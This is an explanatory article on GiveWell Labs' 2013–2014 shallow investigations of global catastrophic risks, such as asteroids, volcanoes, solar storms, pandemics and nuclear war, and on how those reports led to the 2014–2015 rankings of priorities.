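# GiveWell's 2013–2014 shallow investigations of global catastrophic risks

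## What was GiveWell Labs, and how did it make a shallow investigation?

GiveWell's shallow investigations of global catastrophic risks are brief reports on dangers such as asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions, nuclear war and pandemics. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, published most of them in 2013 and 2014. They were part of GiveWell Labs, a research project it ran with the foundation Good Ventures to work out which problems a very large donor should take on. GiveWell used "global catastrophic risk" to mean a risk bad enough to worsen humanity's very long-term course. The possible outcomes range from a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards to the end of industrial civilisation or human extinction.

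### From charities to causes

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007 to tell ordinary donors where to give. Its recommended charities worked on programmes such as malaria bednets, deworming and cash transfers. GiveWell's *Current Research Priorities* (2014) said that these charities served the global poor, relied on interventions supported by rigorous and repeated studies, and accepted thorough public vetting.

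Karnofsky (2011), in *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, described two constraints on GiveWell's usual work. GiveWell chose its areas of focus in advance and disqualified charities that fell outside them. It also could not predict how much money a recommendation would bring, so it could only recommend groups able to use almost any amount. GiveWell Labs would have neither constraint. GiveWell planned to spend a quarter of its research time on the project, and donors committed at least $1 million before anyone knew what it would fund. A few days later, Karnofsky (2011), in *Why GiveWell Labs?*, added that most of GiveWell's influence on giving came through large donors. People who gave more than $1 million a year generally wanted to fund whole projects, and GiveWell had little to offer them.

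Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* traces Labs to a 2011 meeting they had with GiveWell, though Karnofsky's announcement that September did not name them. The following summer, Karnofsky (2012) wrote in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that the two organisations would "act as a single team" where their interests overlapped, with a common priority list, while each kept control of its own money.

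GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. Karnofsky (2014), in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, explained that the partners wanted a name that belonged to neither of them, and that the work was growing into something very different from GiveWell's charity recommendations. The new name was only a brand at first, and the staff still worked for GiveWell or Good Ventures. According to Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, the project became legally independent on 1 June 2017. It dropped the word "Project" from its name in late 2019 and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. As a result, copies of the old reports are on different websites under different names, and they do not always match.

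Labs also moved from looking for outstanding projects to looking for causes by May 2013. GiveWell's *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* (2013) defines a cause as a set of problems or opportunities that involve people and organisations likely to deal with one another, and that require overlapping knowledge to evaluate. Malaria is an example. Someone who knows the field can quickly assess another malaria project, but that knowledge is nearly useless for judging a project in open science. GiveWell had learned how much such knowledge matters by looking at single proposals in unfamiliar fields, where its opinion swung with each new piece of information.

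It compared causes on three criteria, which GiveWell's *Criteria and Summary of Process* (2014) spells out as questions:

- **Importance:** how many people a problem affects, and how deeply.
- **Tractability:** whether there are openings for tangible progress.
- **Crowdedness:** how much others already do about it. Other things equal, GiveWell expected a donor to achieve more where there was less existing philanthropy.

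The organisation later restated crowdedness as its inverse, neglectedness. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* illustrates this with cancer, which causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but gets roughly 100 times as much research funding.

The staff treated these criteria as working assumptions. In March 2014, Alexander Berger, who led the early investigations, discussed them with Katja Grace, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of artificial intelligence. According to Grace's summary (2014), the criteria seemed intuitively right, but it was not certain that they were the key ones. Coefficient Giving now puts significantly more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, because it found tractability hard to judge over the medium term.

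### Why catastrophic risks came onto the list

Karnofsky believed that economic development and people's growing power over their surroundings do good on balance, often in ways nobody expects, and this belief was one of the basic judgments behind GiveWell's approach to giving. In May 2013, *Possible Global Catastrophic Risks* (Karnofsky, 2013) called such risks the "most worrying counterpoint" to this belief. A more connected and powerful world may also be more exposed to a single disaster, and a large enough disaster could halt or reverse the progress that makes development look good.

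He then went through seven dangers and considered, for nearly all of them, whether development makes them worse. He concluded that development mostly reduces the danger from natural pandemics, and from natural disasters such as an asteroid, a supervolcano or a solar flare, because it brings better medicines, surveillance and forecasting. It could either increase or reduce the danger from climate change, the scarcity of some key resource and the rise of an oppressive government. The same was true of more powerful technology in areas such as nuclear weapons, biological weapons and artificial intelligence, though he thought better security would offset that danger only somewhat. The remaining danger is unusual because the worry is that innovation itself slows down or stops.

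Karnofsky thought any of these was quite unlikely to cause complete human extinction in the next hundred years or so. Weapons that could kill everyone would have to be far more destructive than any that existed, and superpowers seemed unlikely to use them. A disease would need a historically unusual combination of deadliness and contagion. Even then, people might survive in remote places or in the protected refuges that many governments probably have. He could also imagine preferring development to stagnation even if development were equally likely to end in extinction or in a much brighter future.

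Karnofsky raised the objection but remained optimistic. His post was also meant to catalogue areas a philanthropist might fund, and GiveWell Labs soon wrote reports on several of the dangers it covered.

### What twenty hours bought

GiveWell budgeted about 20 hours for a shallow investigation. In an August 2013 phone discussion, Karnofsky told Carl Shulman, Robert Wiblin, Paul Christiano and Nick Beckstead how that time was used. All four were interested in how donors choose causes. *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013) is a transcript of the discussion.

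The investigator first found two or three people who knew the field well and asked them who worked in it and what those people were trying to do. Notes of these conversations were then written up. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), GiveWell staff in those years published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, a practice that did not scale as the organisation grew. The investigator then read any documents the experts had sent and wrote the report.

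The report had three standard headings: what the problem is, what a funder could do about it, and who else is working on it. These correspond roughly to importance, tractability and crowdedness. The report then listed open questions and briefly described the process, including the names of the people interviewed. Karnofsky said the aim was to learn the conventional wisdom of a field's experts. Labs gathered views and did little primary research.

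Some topics took longer than the target of twenty hours, and getting a basic feel for the literature on climate change took much longer. Karnofsky (2014) reported in *GiveWell Labs – Progress in 2013 and Plans for 2014* that by March 2014 Labs had 19 shallow investigations and two of medium depth. Most dealt with catastrophic risks or US policy. He wrote that for most of 2013 the staff had been "learning how to learn" and had picked topics partly because they looked tractable at this level of effort. An early report on a risk is therefore weak evidence that GiveWell thought the risk especially serious.

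A medium-depth investigation put much the same questions to about 30 people over several months. Karnofsky's reason for having this stage was that with 30 interviews there was less danger of hearing only what a couple of people happened to think. That danger was the main weakness of a shallow investigation. He said in the phone discussion that before a shallow investigation, the staff knew about as much as someone who had read one magazine article on the subject. Afterward, they had at least talked to a couple of experts and had a more realistic picture of the debates and of the room for a new funder.

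The others on the call urged GiveWell to put more effort into studying the long-run effects of its choices, over decades or even centuries. Karnofsky agreed that such questions were very important but doubted that an hour spent on them would yield much. He said a rough calculation about the far future would not persuade him to drop a promising cause that few others were funding. In some ways, his favourite question at that stage was how crowded a cause already was, because it was so answerable.

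This is a sensible way to ration research time, but a method built around answerable questions will tend to leave out the question of how much the far future matters. Much of the case for working on catastrophic risks depends on the answer.

In a note at the top of its general report on catastrophic risks, GiveWell (2014) warned that staff typically stopped work on a shallow investigation after a fixed amount of time, whether or not they had answered every question. GiveWell described the result as "not researched and vetted to the same level as our standard recommendations". It was meant to help GiveWell decide what to research next.

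### A worked example: the general report of February 2014

That general report treats catastrophic risks as a class and leaves specific risks, such as asteroids and pandemics, to separate reports. The investigation behind it, which GiveWell called "rather cursory", consisted mainly of two interviews. GiveWell interviewed Shulman, then a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, on 25 September 2013, and Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a week later. The only other sources listed in Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), a later copy of the report, are two academic papers and two tax filings.

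Both men worked for groups that appear in the report as the field's main organisations. Shulman had ties to two of them, since he had also introduced himself in the August phone discussion as a research fellow at MIRI. This was probably hard to avoid in such a small field. But GiveWell heard only from people who already worked on these risks, and Shulman himself pointed out that this can create bias, because people who think the risks are large are more likely to write about them.

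GiveWell found no reliable estimate of the total risk, and Baum knew of no credible figure even for the next decade or two. Existing estimates varied widely. The astronomer Martin Rees had given humanity a 50% chance of surviving the century, but Baum thought this estimate was sensitive to many poorly understood details. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, had assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction every year, which compounds to nearly 10% over a century.

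GiveWell made its own rough estimate of natural risks in a footnote. The fossil record shows five mass extinctions in roughly the last 540 million years, each with a loss of more than three-quarters of estimated species. That is about one per 100 million years, which implies a baseline risk of around one in a million per century. GiveWell could readily believe a figure ten or a hundred times higher or lower, so the range runs from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million per century.

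The footnote acknowledges that this baseline is crude. It works only if mass extinctions, which mostly unfolded over geological time, are a fair proxy for a catastrophe that strikes people. GiveWell's definition of a global catastrophe also includes events much milder than the loss of most species. A natural disaster that wrecked industrial civilisation would qualify but might leave little trace in the fossil record, so the baseline is more likely too low than too high for the risks GiveWell had in mind.

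GiveWell guessed, "with very limited confidence", that new human technology was significantly more dangerous than nature, and that the danger would probably grow in the coming decades. The argument came largely from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute. Humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so they are unlikely to cause its extinction in the next hundred. It has no such record of surviving engineered pathogens or intelligent machines. Baum agreed on balance, also with low confidence, and noted that biomedical research might produce deadly viruses or very effective vaccines.

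The report is vaguer about what a funder could do. GiveWell listed options such as reducing the chance of major wars, stockpiling food, protecting people and knowledge so that survivors could rebuild, and regulating dangerous technology. The most practical suggestion, from Baum's notes, is that governments will accept such preparations more easily if they also help with ordinary disasters like hurricanes and droughts. But GiveWell said it had no good sense of which measures would work best or how extra money would reduce risk.

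Crowdedness was the easiest thing to assess, as one would expect from Karnofsky's preference. GiveWell named seven organisations working on catastrophic risks in general, which together spent a few million dollars a year. The two largest, the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, had annual budgets of about $1.1 million each. The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had one employee, whom it shared with the Future of Humanity Institute. Karnofsky wrote a month later that a serious commitment to a cause would probably mean $5 million to $30 million a year. Even $5 million a year might have doubled the field's total spending.

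GiveWell took no strong view on whether to fund work on single risks, such as nuclear or biological weapons, or on global catastrophic risks as a whole, though it felt it understood somewhat better what money could do about single risks. It also left open how much moral weight the far future deserves. Some philosophers, including Derek Parfit, hold that losing humanity's whole future would be far worse than even a war that killed 99% of people, while others disagree, according to Shulman's notes. Whatever the answer, GiveWell saw a reason to be interested in these risks, because governments and companies may have too little incentive to deal with unlikely disasters whose harm everyone would share.

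The page is dated February 2014, but GiveWell edited it afterwards. Its list of companion reports now includes a 2015 report on atomically precise manufacturing, the hypothetical building of products atom by atom. Open Philanthropy later put a copy of the page on its own site, with the long warning about vetting replaced by one line describing a shallow investigation as a brief look at an area.

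## What did the reports conclude about each risk?

GiveWell completed its reports on individual risks between March 2013 and May 2014. It began with asteroids, for which scientists could supply good numbers, but it found almost no good numbers for nuclear war or engineered diseases.

### Asteroids

GiveWell published its asteroid report in March 2013, and chose the topic partly because the risk is unusually easy to quantify. Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids pass near Earth, and they know how many they have found. According to NASA, they had found every one larger than 10 kilometres across, the size thought to have killed the dinosaurs, and 911 of an estimated 981 (93%) larger than 1 kilometre. An impact by a 1-kilometre asteroid could have global effects, but none of the 911 threatens Earth in the next few centuries.

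Each asteroid that turns out to be harmless lowers the estimated risk. Scientists once estimated that impacts kill an average of about 1,000 people a year over very long periods, although almost nobody dies in most years. In 2010 the US National Research Council estimated the remaining risk at 91 deaths a year.

GiveWell later used a figure of about 1 in 100,000 per century for the remaining risk of a large impact. This is 7% of the full risk of 1 in 7,000 per century (1 in 700,000 per year), because 7% of the asteroids were still untracked. The calculation assumes that the untracked asteroids are typical of the whole group. Large ones are easier to spot, so the untracked ones are probably smaller than average and the figure may be a little high.

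To reduce the risk from asteroids much further, astronomers would need a new telescope. The B612 Foundation, a non-profit, wanted to launch one for $450 million and catalogue 90% of asteroids larger than 140 metres. Congress had set NASA the same target, to be met by 2020. Even meeting it by 2030 would have cost about $50 million a year, but NASA was getting about $20 million. GiveWell thought the issue was still on the government's agenda to some extent.

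Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, estimated that searches for these objects had saved 19,000 lives on average, at about $31,600 each. He put the cost of the searches at $600 million and the original chance of a catastrophic impact at 1 in 5,000 per century. He assumed that such an impact would kill 1.9 billion people and that early detection gave a 1 in 20 chance of preventing those deaths. The result depends heavily on the 1 in 20 figure, which is a placeholder.

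Newberry put the remaining risk at 1 in 120,000 per century, close to GiveWell's figure, and the cost of tracking the remaining asteroids at $75,000 per life saved. But the cost estimate leaves out the 1 in 20 assumption and treats detection as if it prevented nearly all the deaths. Including that assumption raises the cost to about $1.5 million per life saved. Newberry also cites roughly $3,500 per life saved for the best traditional charities. Unless one gives great weight to future generations, the cost-effective part of the work was already done when GiveWell investigated.

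### Volcanoes

Stephen Sparks, a volcanologist at the University of Bristol, told GiveWell that engineers cannot prevent a large eruption because volcanoes release far too much energy. GiveWell's June report (2013) therefore deals with prediction and preparation.

Large volcanic eruptions mainly threaten the food supply, because ash buries crops and particles in the atmosphere cool the planet for several years. Volcanologists grade eruptions on a logarithmic scale, and those of magnitude 7 or more happen every few hundred years. The most recent was Mount Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, after which crops failed as far away as New England.

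GiveWell's sources disagreed about how often larger volcanic eruptions occur. A published study estimated one eruption of magnitude 8 or more every 30,000 years, while Sparks, using new and unpublished data, estimated one every 10,000 to 15,000. For magnitude 9, estimates ranged from one every 30,000 years to one every 30 million. Part of the gap may exist because the published study classified the Toba eruption, about 75,000 years ago, as magnitude 8, while Sparks classified it as magnitude 9.

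In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stephen Sparks* (2013), Sparks argues that even a magnitude 9 volcanic eruption is unlikely to cause human extinction, because humans and their ancestors have survived eruptions of that size. He wants researchers to concentrate on magnitude 7 eruptions, which are far more common and still disruptive enough to warrant study.

GiveWell concluded that volcanoes were much more likely than asteroids to cause a given amount of harm. It knew of no major organisation working to limit the harm to people from eruptions. Sparks suggested better monitoring and modelling, and Sean Brocklebank, an economist who supported GiveWell, suggested food stocks and plans for emergency farming. GiveWell had little idea what these measures would cost or achieve.

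### Geomagnetic storms

A geomagnetic storm occurs when a cloud of magnetised matter from the sun strikes the Earth's magnetic field. The storm drives currents into long power lines, and these currents can overheat the large transformers at the ends. In March 1989 a storm blacked out most of Québec, though 83% of the power was back within nine hours. GiveWell finished its shallow review of this risk in May 2014, but the surviving page, Open Philanthropy's *Geomagnetic Storms*, is a 2015 revision.

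GiveWell read official risk assessments and interviewed one person, John Kappenman, a consultant who campaigned for better protection of the grid. According to GiveWell's *Conversation with John Kappenman on August 6, 2013* (2013), he put the chance of a storm that wrecks transformers around the world at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 each year, or roughly 5% to 10% per decade. The United States might have to replace about 500 transformers, each of which takes about four months to assemble, and the factories would also lack power. He thought the blackout could last for years, and that $1 billion of blocking devices would protect the US grid.

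Other sources were much less alarming. The power industry's standards body expected a severe storm to damage only older transformers, and the US Department of Homeland Security noted that the most extreme estimates all came from Kappenman. GiveWell guessed, with low confidence, that he had overstated the risk.

GiveWell then commissioned David Roodman to study geomagnetic storms in more depth. Much of the public alarm came from a 2012 paper by Peter Riley, who put the chance of another storm like the "Carrington event" of 1859 at 12% per decade. Riley had assumed that storm strengths follow a power law, in which the number of storms might halve each time their strength doubles, so giant storms remain fairly common. Giant storms would be much rarer if the number halved with each fixed increase in strength.

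In GiveWell's *Geomagnetic storms* (2015), Roodman tested this assumption on the 373 storms recorded between 1957 and 2014. The strongest, in 1989, measured 589 on the standard index, and researchers put the Carrington event at about 850. A power law gave a 17.6% chance per decade of a storm as strong as Carrington, but it fitted the largest storms badly. A more flexible curve from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, fitted them better and gave a 0.33% chance, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 4%.

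Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, objected in the comments that the data left out the Carrington event. One such storm in the 20 decades since the industrial revolution suggests a chance of about 5% per decade, which was also Ord's best guess. Roodman's model gave only about a 6.6% chance of a Carrington-sized storm in all 20 decades combined. Roodman agreed that more could be done on this point.

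Roodman later found that his method was unreliable for small samples. In *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic “Big One”* (2017), he raised his estimate to 0.70% per decade and widened the interval to between zero and 11.6%. His best estimate is still far below Riley's 12%, but the top of his range is now close to it.

A large storm would also not necessarily cause a catastrophe. In *The risk of geomagnetic storms to the grid*, Roodman (2015) put the chance of catastrophe at well under 1% per decade. But in GiveWell's *Coming down to earth*, he found mixed evidence on how storms affect transformers. Field tests were reassuring, although they used steady currents and left out the normal power load. In South Africa, however, eight transformers slowly deteriorated after a storm in 2003 and failed weeks or months later. He suspected that moderate storms might do more harm over months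 than extreme ones do in minutes, and he thought research on this was worth funding.

### Biosecurity

GiveWell conducted the four interviews for *Biosecurity* (January 2014) between July and October 2013. GiveWell's *Marc Lipsitch, Professor of Epidemiology, Harvard University School of Public Health* (29 January 2014) summarises a further conversation about risky research and disease surveillance.

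A later copy of the report, Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity*, names the four people. Michael Osterholm and Tom Inglesby ran research centres on infectious disease and health security. Paula Olsiewski had run the Sloan Foundation's biosecurity programme, and Jennifer Olsen managed work on pandemics at the Skoll Global Threats Fund. All four had worked on the problem professionally, so GiveWell did not hear from an outsider who might have argued that the field exaggerated the danger.

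GiveWell guessed that natural pandemics were the largest current threat. The influenza of 1918 killed about 50 million people. A similar virus would now spread much faster, though modern medicine would save many of the sick. Inglesby warned that an H5N1 bird flu pandemic could be many times worse than the 1918 one. H5N1 had killed about half of the people known to have caught it, compared with 1–2% for the 1918 virus. It rarely passed between people, but he thought relatively few genetic changes might let it spread as easily as seasonal flu. H5N1's recorded fatality rate is probably higher than a pandemic's would be, since mild cases are less likely to be recorded, but even a much lower rate would be terrible.

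The interviewees gave differing views of the risk from terrorism. Osterholm thought the most likely attacks would do less damage to public health than a flu pandemic. Anthrax is not contagious, and the US government could control smallpox within months because it stockpiles the vaccine. Inglesby stressed how available the means were, since a biological weapon takes much less expertise than a nuclear one. Olsiewski recalled that the Soviet Union had employed about 20,000 people on a secret weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. None of them could offer a probability, and Inglesby said the risk should be called indeterminate rather than low.

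The third danger was "dual use" research, which has legitimate aims but could also cause harm. In 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his team had altered H5N1 so that it could infect ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans. Such a virus might escape from a laboratory, or someone might use the published work to make a weapon. Olsiewski said that few US laws restricted such experiments, especially in private companies.

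GiveWell expected the danger from laboratory-made pathogens to grow as the technology improved and people needed less training to use it. A laboratory could at least conceivably make a pathogen much worse than any that has evolved. GiveWell had seen no systematic estimate of the risk, and it left open whether biological threats already amounted to a global catastrophic risk.

GiveWell found that the US government spent about $5.6 billion on civilian biosecurity in 2012, but only $478 million of that, under 10%, went to programmes devoted exclusively to biosecurity. The rest went to programmes that also had other aims, such as general disaster preparation. Foundations spent very little. The Sloan Foundation had spent $44 million between 2000 and 2010 and then stopped. The Skoll Global Threats Fund was the only foundation GiveWell knew of with a dedicated programme, and it had spent about $1.5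 million in 2011.

GiveWell expected advocacy to be the most useful role for a new donor, who could not hope to match the government. Possible aims included better disease surveillance, stricter oversight of dual use research, and more work on vaccines and treatments. There seemed to be room for improvement, since a 2011 report had given the United States an F on five of seven measures of readiness for a global biological crisis. GiveWell had found a serious problem with very few private funders, but it had no strong sense of which approaches would work.

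### Nuclear weapons

GiveWell's *Nuclear security* (July 2013) concentrates on war between states. GiveWell thought a global nuclear war was extremely unlikely, and less likely than during the Cold War, but had no estimate of its probability. Its main named source was George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who saw the greatest danger in South Asia. A terrorist attack on an Indian city might lead India to invade Pakistan, which had pledged to answer any attack on its territory with a nuclear bomb.

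Donors could support arms reductions, efforts to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, or informal diplomacy between rivals. Perkovich's examples of informal diplomacy included meetings between retired leaders and an agreement to give notice of missile tests. GiveWell could not say which of the three approaches gave the best return. The report does not mention nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that might follow a large nuclear war. GiveWell covered it only in a 2015 rewrite, *Nuclear weapons policy*.

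Unlike most of these risks, nuclear war already had an established group of private funders. Foundations spent about $31 million a year between 2010 and 2012. The largest, the MacArthur Foundation, spent an estimated $8.5 million in 2012, more than a quarter of the annual total. MacArthur announced in 2021 that it would leave the field, and philanthropic funding shrank after it withdrew, leaving the field less crowded than when GiveWell described it in 2013.

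### Climate change and geoengineering

Climate change was the most heavily funded risk on the list. In an overview published in May and updated in November, GiveWell (2013) expected unchecked warming to do great harm through hunger, flooding, extreme weather and disease. US philanthropists were spending a few hundred million dollars a year on the problem and the federal government about $8 billion, mostly on cleaner technology.

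GiveWell noted that in the official scenarios, the world of 2100 would be much better off than today's, even after climate damage. In Open Philanthropy's *Review of “Climate Change Impacts” by Givewell*, an outside reviewer calls this "an obvious fallacy" because every scenario assumed economic growth from the start. The objection is fair, since those scenarios cannot show that growth would survive severe warming, which is what someone worried about a catastrophe needs to know.

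GiveWell's (2013) companion page on extreme outcomes, published in November, addresses that question more directly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had called warming of 2.4–6.4ºC by 2100 "likely" if emissions stayed high. From the panel's definition of "likely", GiveWell inferred around a 10% chance of more than 6.4ºC. Many economic models assume that damage grows with the square of the temperature rise. Under that assumption, a 10% chance of 6.4ºC is about as bad as a certain rise of 2ºC, but GiveWell thought the real damage at high temperatures could be far worse.

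GiveWell became more interested in geoengineering, or large-scale intervention in the climate, and gave it a medium-depth investigation that concentrated on ways to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. *Geoengineering Research* (Karnofsky, October 2013) reported that the field received only about $11 million a year, though this was probably an underestimate. Reflecting sunlight might quickly stop or reverse warming in a climate emergency, but it might also cause environmental damage and disputes over who has the right to do it.

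Some of the experts were unsure that a new funder would help. More attention could make a risky intervention more likely, or make cuts in emissions seem less urgent. Karnofsky was very wary of entering a field where experts had these doubts. GiveWell paused the work because the next step would probably take a full-time specialist.

### Antibiotic resistance and disaster shelters

Bacteria were becoming resistant faster than companies were developing new antibiotics, which are hard to discover and not very profitable. Open Philanthropy's *Antibiotic Resistance* (November 2013) says that losing these drugs would be extremely harmful but probably would not undo most of the medical progress of the 20th century. About three-quarters of the fall in US deaths from infectious disease that century came before antibiotics were widely used. GiveWell found no systematic estimate of how many people might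 die, and Coefficient Giving later returned to the subject to estimate the health burden. The US government was already spending heavily, and one institute alone spent more than $200 million in 2007. Donors could press for new drugs or for more careful use of old ones.

GiveWell also paid Nick Beckstead, who later joined its staff, to study whether better shelters would help humanity recover from a catastrophe. He was pessimistic, and GiveWell's *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery* (February 2014) gives two main reasons for agreeing with him. Governments and private companies had already built many shelters, and some people already live in remote places or serve on submarines. GiveWell also found it hard to think of a disaster that would kill everyone except a few people in a bunker. An engineered pandemic was the most plausible case, but GiveWell thought there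 were better ways to deal with that risk.

### The findings in brief

| Risk or response | Date | Main numbers | GiveWell's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | March 2013 | 93% of those over 1 km tracked; 91 expected deaths a year | Much of the risk already removed |
| Climate change | May 2013, updated November | About $8 billion a year in US federal money | Very harmful, but heavily funded |
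| Volcanoes | June 2013 | Magnitude 7 or more every few hundred years | Cannot be prevented; little work on the human cost |
| Nuclear war | July 2013 | $31 million a year from foundations | Very unlikely but catastrophic; established funders |
| Geoengineering research | October 2013 | About $11 million a year | Neglected, but risky and disputed |
| Antibiotic resistance | November 2013 | Over $200 million from one US institute in 2007 | Serious and growing; death toll unknown |
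| Biosecurity | January 2014 | $5.6 billion in US federal money; $1.5 million from the one dedicated foundation programme | Growing threat; advocacy the likely role |
| Disaster shelters | February 2014 | Over 1,000 shelters claimed by one company | Other approaches more promising |
| Geomagnetic storms | May 2014 | Kappenman: 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 a year | Risk probably overstated, but poorly understood |

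## How did the reports become a ranking of priorities?

GiveWell wrote its shallow reports one risk at a time. In June 2014, Alexander Berger's *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* compared the risks and named the causes he would choose. He first used GiveWell's three criteria to consider whether catastrophic risks as a class suited a philanthropist.

Global catastrophic risks did well on importance, although natural catastrophes are so rare that they kill perhaps hundreds or thousands of people in an average year. The case for importance therefore rests on new technologies, which could be far more dangerous, and on how much weight one gives to future generations.

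These risks also did well on crowdedness because, as in the general report, governments and companies have too little incentive to prepare for such unlikely disasters. Berger added that most of the people who would benefit are not yet born. Only climate change and nuclear security received large philanthropic sums, and he knew of no other catastrophic risk on which donors spent even $10 million a year.

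The case for funding work on these risks was weakest on tractability. People have little practice with such disasters and may have to get their response right the first time. A donor would also struggle to know whether a grant had reduced the risk. Berger tentatively judged that the high stakes and the small number of others working on the risks outweighed this weakness. Weighing the criteria against each other in this way is debatable, because if money cannot reduce a risk at all, the other two criteria do not matter.

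Berger would have picked biosecurity first, geoengineering research and governance second, and artificial intelligence (AI) third. He thought each might carry a 1% or greater risk of extreme harm in the next 50 to 100 years, but found such figures very difficult to estimate. Nuclear weapons could do comparable damage but already had more funders.

Biosecurity appealed to him because a single programme could address both natural pandemics, a credible current threat, and engineered ones, a more speculative future threat. Geoengineering might be cheap enough for even a small country to attempt alone, which could lead to conflict. He was least sure about AI, which GiveWell had not finished investigating. Karnofsky rated it higher and said so in a note added to the post.

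Berger said the order was his own and that colleagues might disagree. He also noted that most people who compared these risks had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. GiveWell also had strong ties to the movement, so the shortlist had faced little outside criticism, and he planned to look for more.

### The argument from human survival

All three contenders are wholly or partly human-made. Berger had tentatively concluded that natural risks were smaller. He based this partly on the findings on asteroids, volcanoes and solar storms, and partly on the general report's argument that humans have already survived natural hazards for a very long time, an argument he also quantified.

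Suppose nature had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity in each 10,000-year period. Humans would have a 90% chance of surviving one period and about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of surviving 30 in a row, or 300,000 years. Humans have lasted several hundred thousand years, so the true risk is probably lower.

The argument sets a fairly loose limit. A risk of 10% per 10,000 years is about 0.1% per century. At a tenth of that risk, or 1 in 10,000 per century, humans would have had about a 74% chance of lasting 300,000 years, so their survival does not rule out the top of the range GiveWell had given for natural risks in its general report.

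Berger acknowledged that "anthropic bias" can make this kind of reasoning suspect, because only survivors can look back on their own survival. If 1,000 species like ours each faced the 10% risk, about 42 would last 300,000 years. Their members would all see an unbroken record of survival and might wrongly conclude that they had been safe.

He answered that the evidence on particular hazards supports the same conclusion, since GiveWell knew of no natural risk that looked likely to cause human extinction. The evidence is especially good for asteroids, because astronomers count the objects in orbit now, and that count does not depend on whether humans were lucky in the past. His answer is weaker for volcanoes, because geologists have to infer their frequency from past eruptions.

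Berger also conceded that modern reliance on connected infrastructure might make some old hazards newly dangerous. Volcanologists have since pressed this objection. No civilisation has experienced an eruption of magnitude 8 or more, since the last one happened about 26,000 years ago. Much of the world's food now comes from a few regions and travels through a few narrow shipping routes. The volcanologists estimate the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more this century at about 1 in 6.

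One reply is that wealth and trade also protect people. Tambora, the magnitude 7 eruption of 1815, killed perhaps 200,000 people, or about 0.02% of the world's population. Poverty is a major cause of famine, and the world is much richer now. The volcanologists answer that governments may ban food exports in a crisis, when other countries most need to import.

Both sides accept Berger's point that an eruption is very unlikely to cause extinction by itself. But the end of industrial civilisation would also be a global catastrophe. Industrial civilisation did not exist for nearly all of the 300,000 years that humans have survived, so their survival is almost no evidence about that danger. Volcanoes might still have ranked low, because GiveWell knew of little that a donor could do about them.

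### From commitments to a "big bet"

GiveWell's main goal for 2014 was to make "substantial commitments" to some causes in US policy and catastrophic risk, so that it could start learning how to build expertise in a cause and find good grants. Each commitment would probably mean $5 million to $30 million a year in funding and a staff member who spent much of their time on the cause for several years. GiveWell called the goal a stretch and thought it might well miss it.

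In October, *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* (Karnofsky, 2014) still listed biosecurity and geoengineering as the top contenders, with AI under investigation. Howie Lempel had taken over the work on catastrophic risks from Berger, who was now concentrating on US policy. Karnofsky warned that the decision might be delayed by a couple of months.

GiveWell announced its decision in March 2015, in its *Open Philanthropy Project update*, but by then it had changed its plan. The staff would now keep a longer list of causes and act where a high-priority cause coincided with an especially good grant or job candidate, rather than commit major time and money to a few causes up front. Their new goal was to be in the late stages of at least one "big bet" on catastrophic risks within six months, meaning a full-time hire or a grant of at least $5 million.

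The change made sense for small fields. Few researchers worked on geoengineering or AI risk, so a specialist with millions to spend might have had to create demand for the money, and GiveWell was not sure that would be wise. Biosecurity, by contrast, was large and complicated, with many possible grantees. Governments already spent heavily on it, so a donor might influence far more money than it gave. GiveWell also considered it the most threatening risk on the list, except possibly AI.

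GiveWell said it had fulfilled the spirit of its 2014 goal about a month late. That was a generous assessment, since it had not yet hired a specialist or made a major grant for any catastrophic risk. Six months later, in September, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* (2015) reported that the staff had put the most effort into a $1.2 million grant for AI research, well below the $5 million mark. The staff thought they had spent too long on the grant and should have made more progress on the biosecurity search.

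### The two rankings of 2015

GiveWell published a summary sheet with each of these updates. In March, GiveWell gave nearly every cause a priority from 1 to 5 and informally rated the danger, the opportunities for a donor and the need for a specialist. It also described how likely the worst scenarios were, mostly in phrases such as "highly uncertain but quite plausible". When a reader asked about another phrase, "somewhat conjunctive", Karnofsky explained in the comments on the March post that the scenario needed several specific events to happen together. He wrote that this was most of what the staff had to go on for the most uncertain risks.

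In September GiveWell replaced the likelihoods with relative ratings for two grades of disaster. *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead, 2015) defines a Level 1 event as a chain of events that kills hundreds of millions of people, such as an extreme pandemic, and a Level 2 event as one that causes human extinction, such as a pandemic engineered to kill everyone.

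| Cause | Priority, March 2015 | Status, September 2015 | Level 1 risk | Level 2 risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1 | Search for a full-time specialist | High | High |
| Artificial intelligence | 2 | Trial hire | High | High |
| Geoengineering | 2 | 2, unlikely soon | Medium-high | Medium |
| Geomagnetic storms | 2 | 2, unlikely soon | Medium-low | Low |
| Work across several risks | 2 | 2, unlikely soon | Not rated | Not rated |
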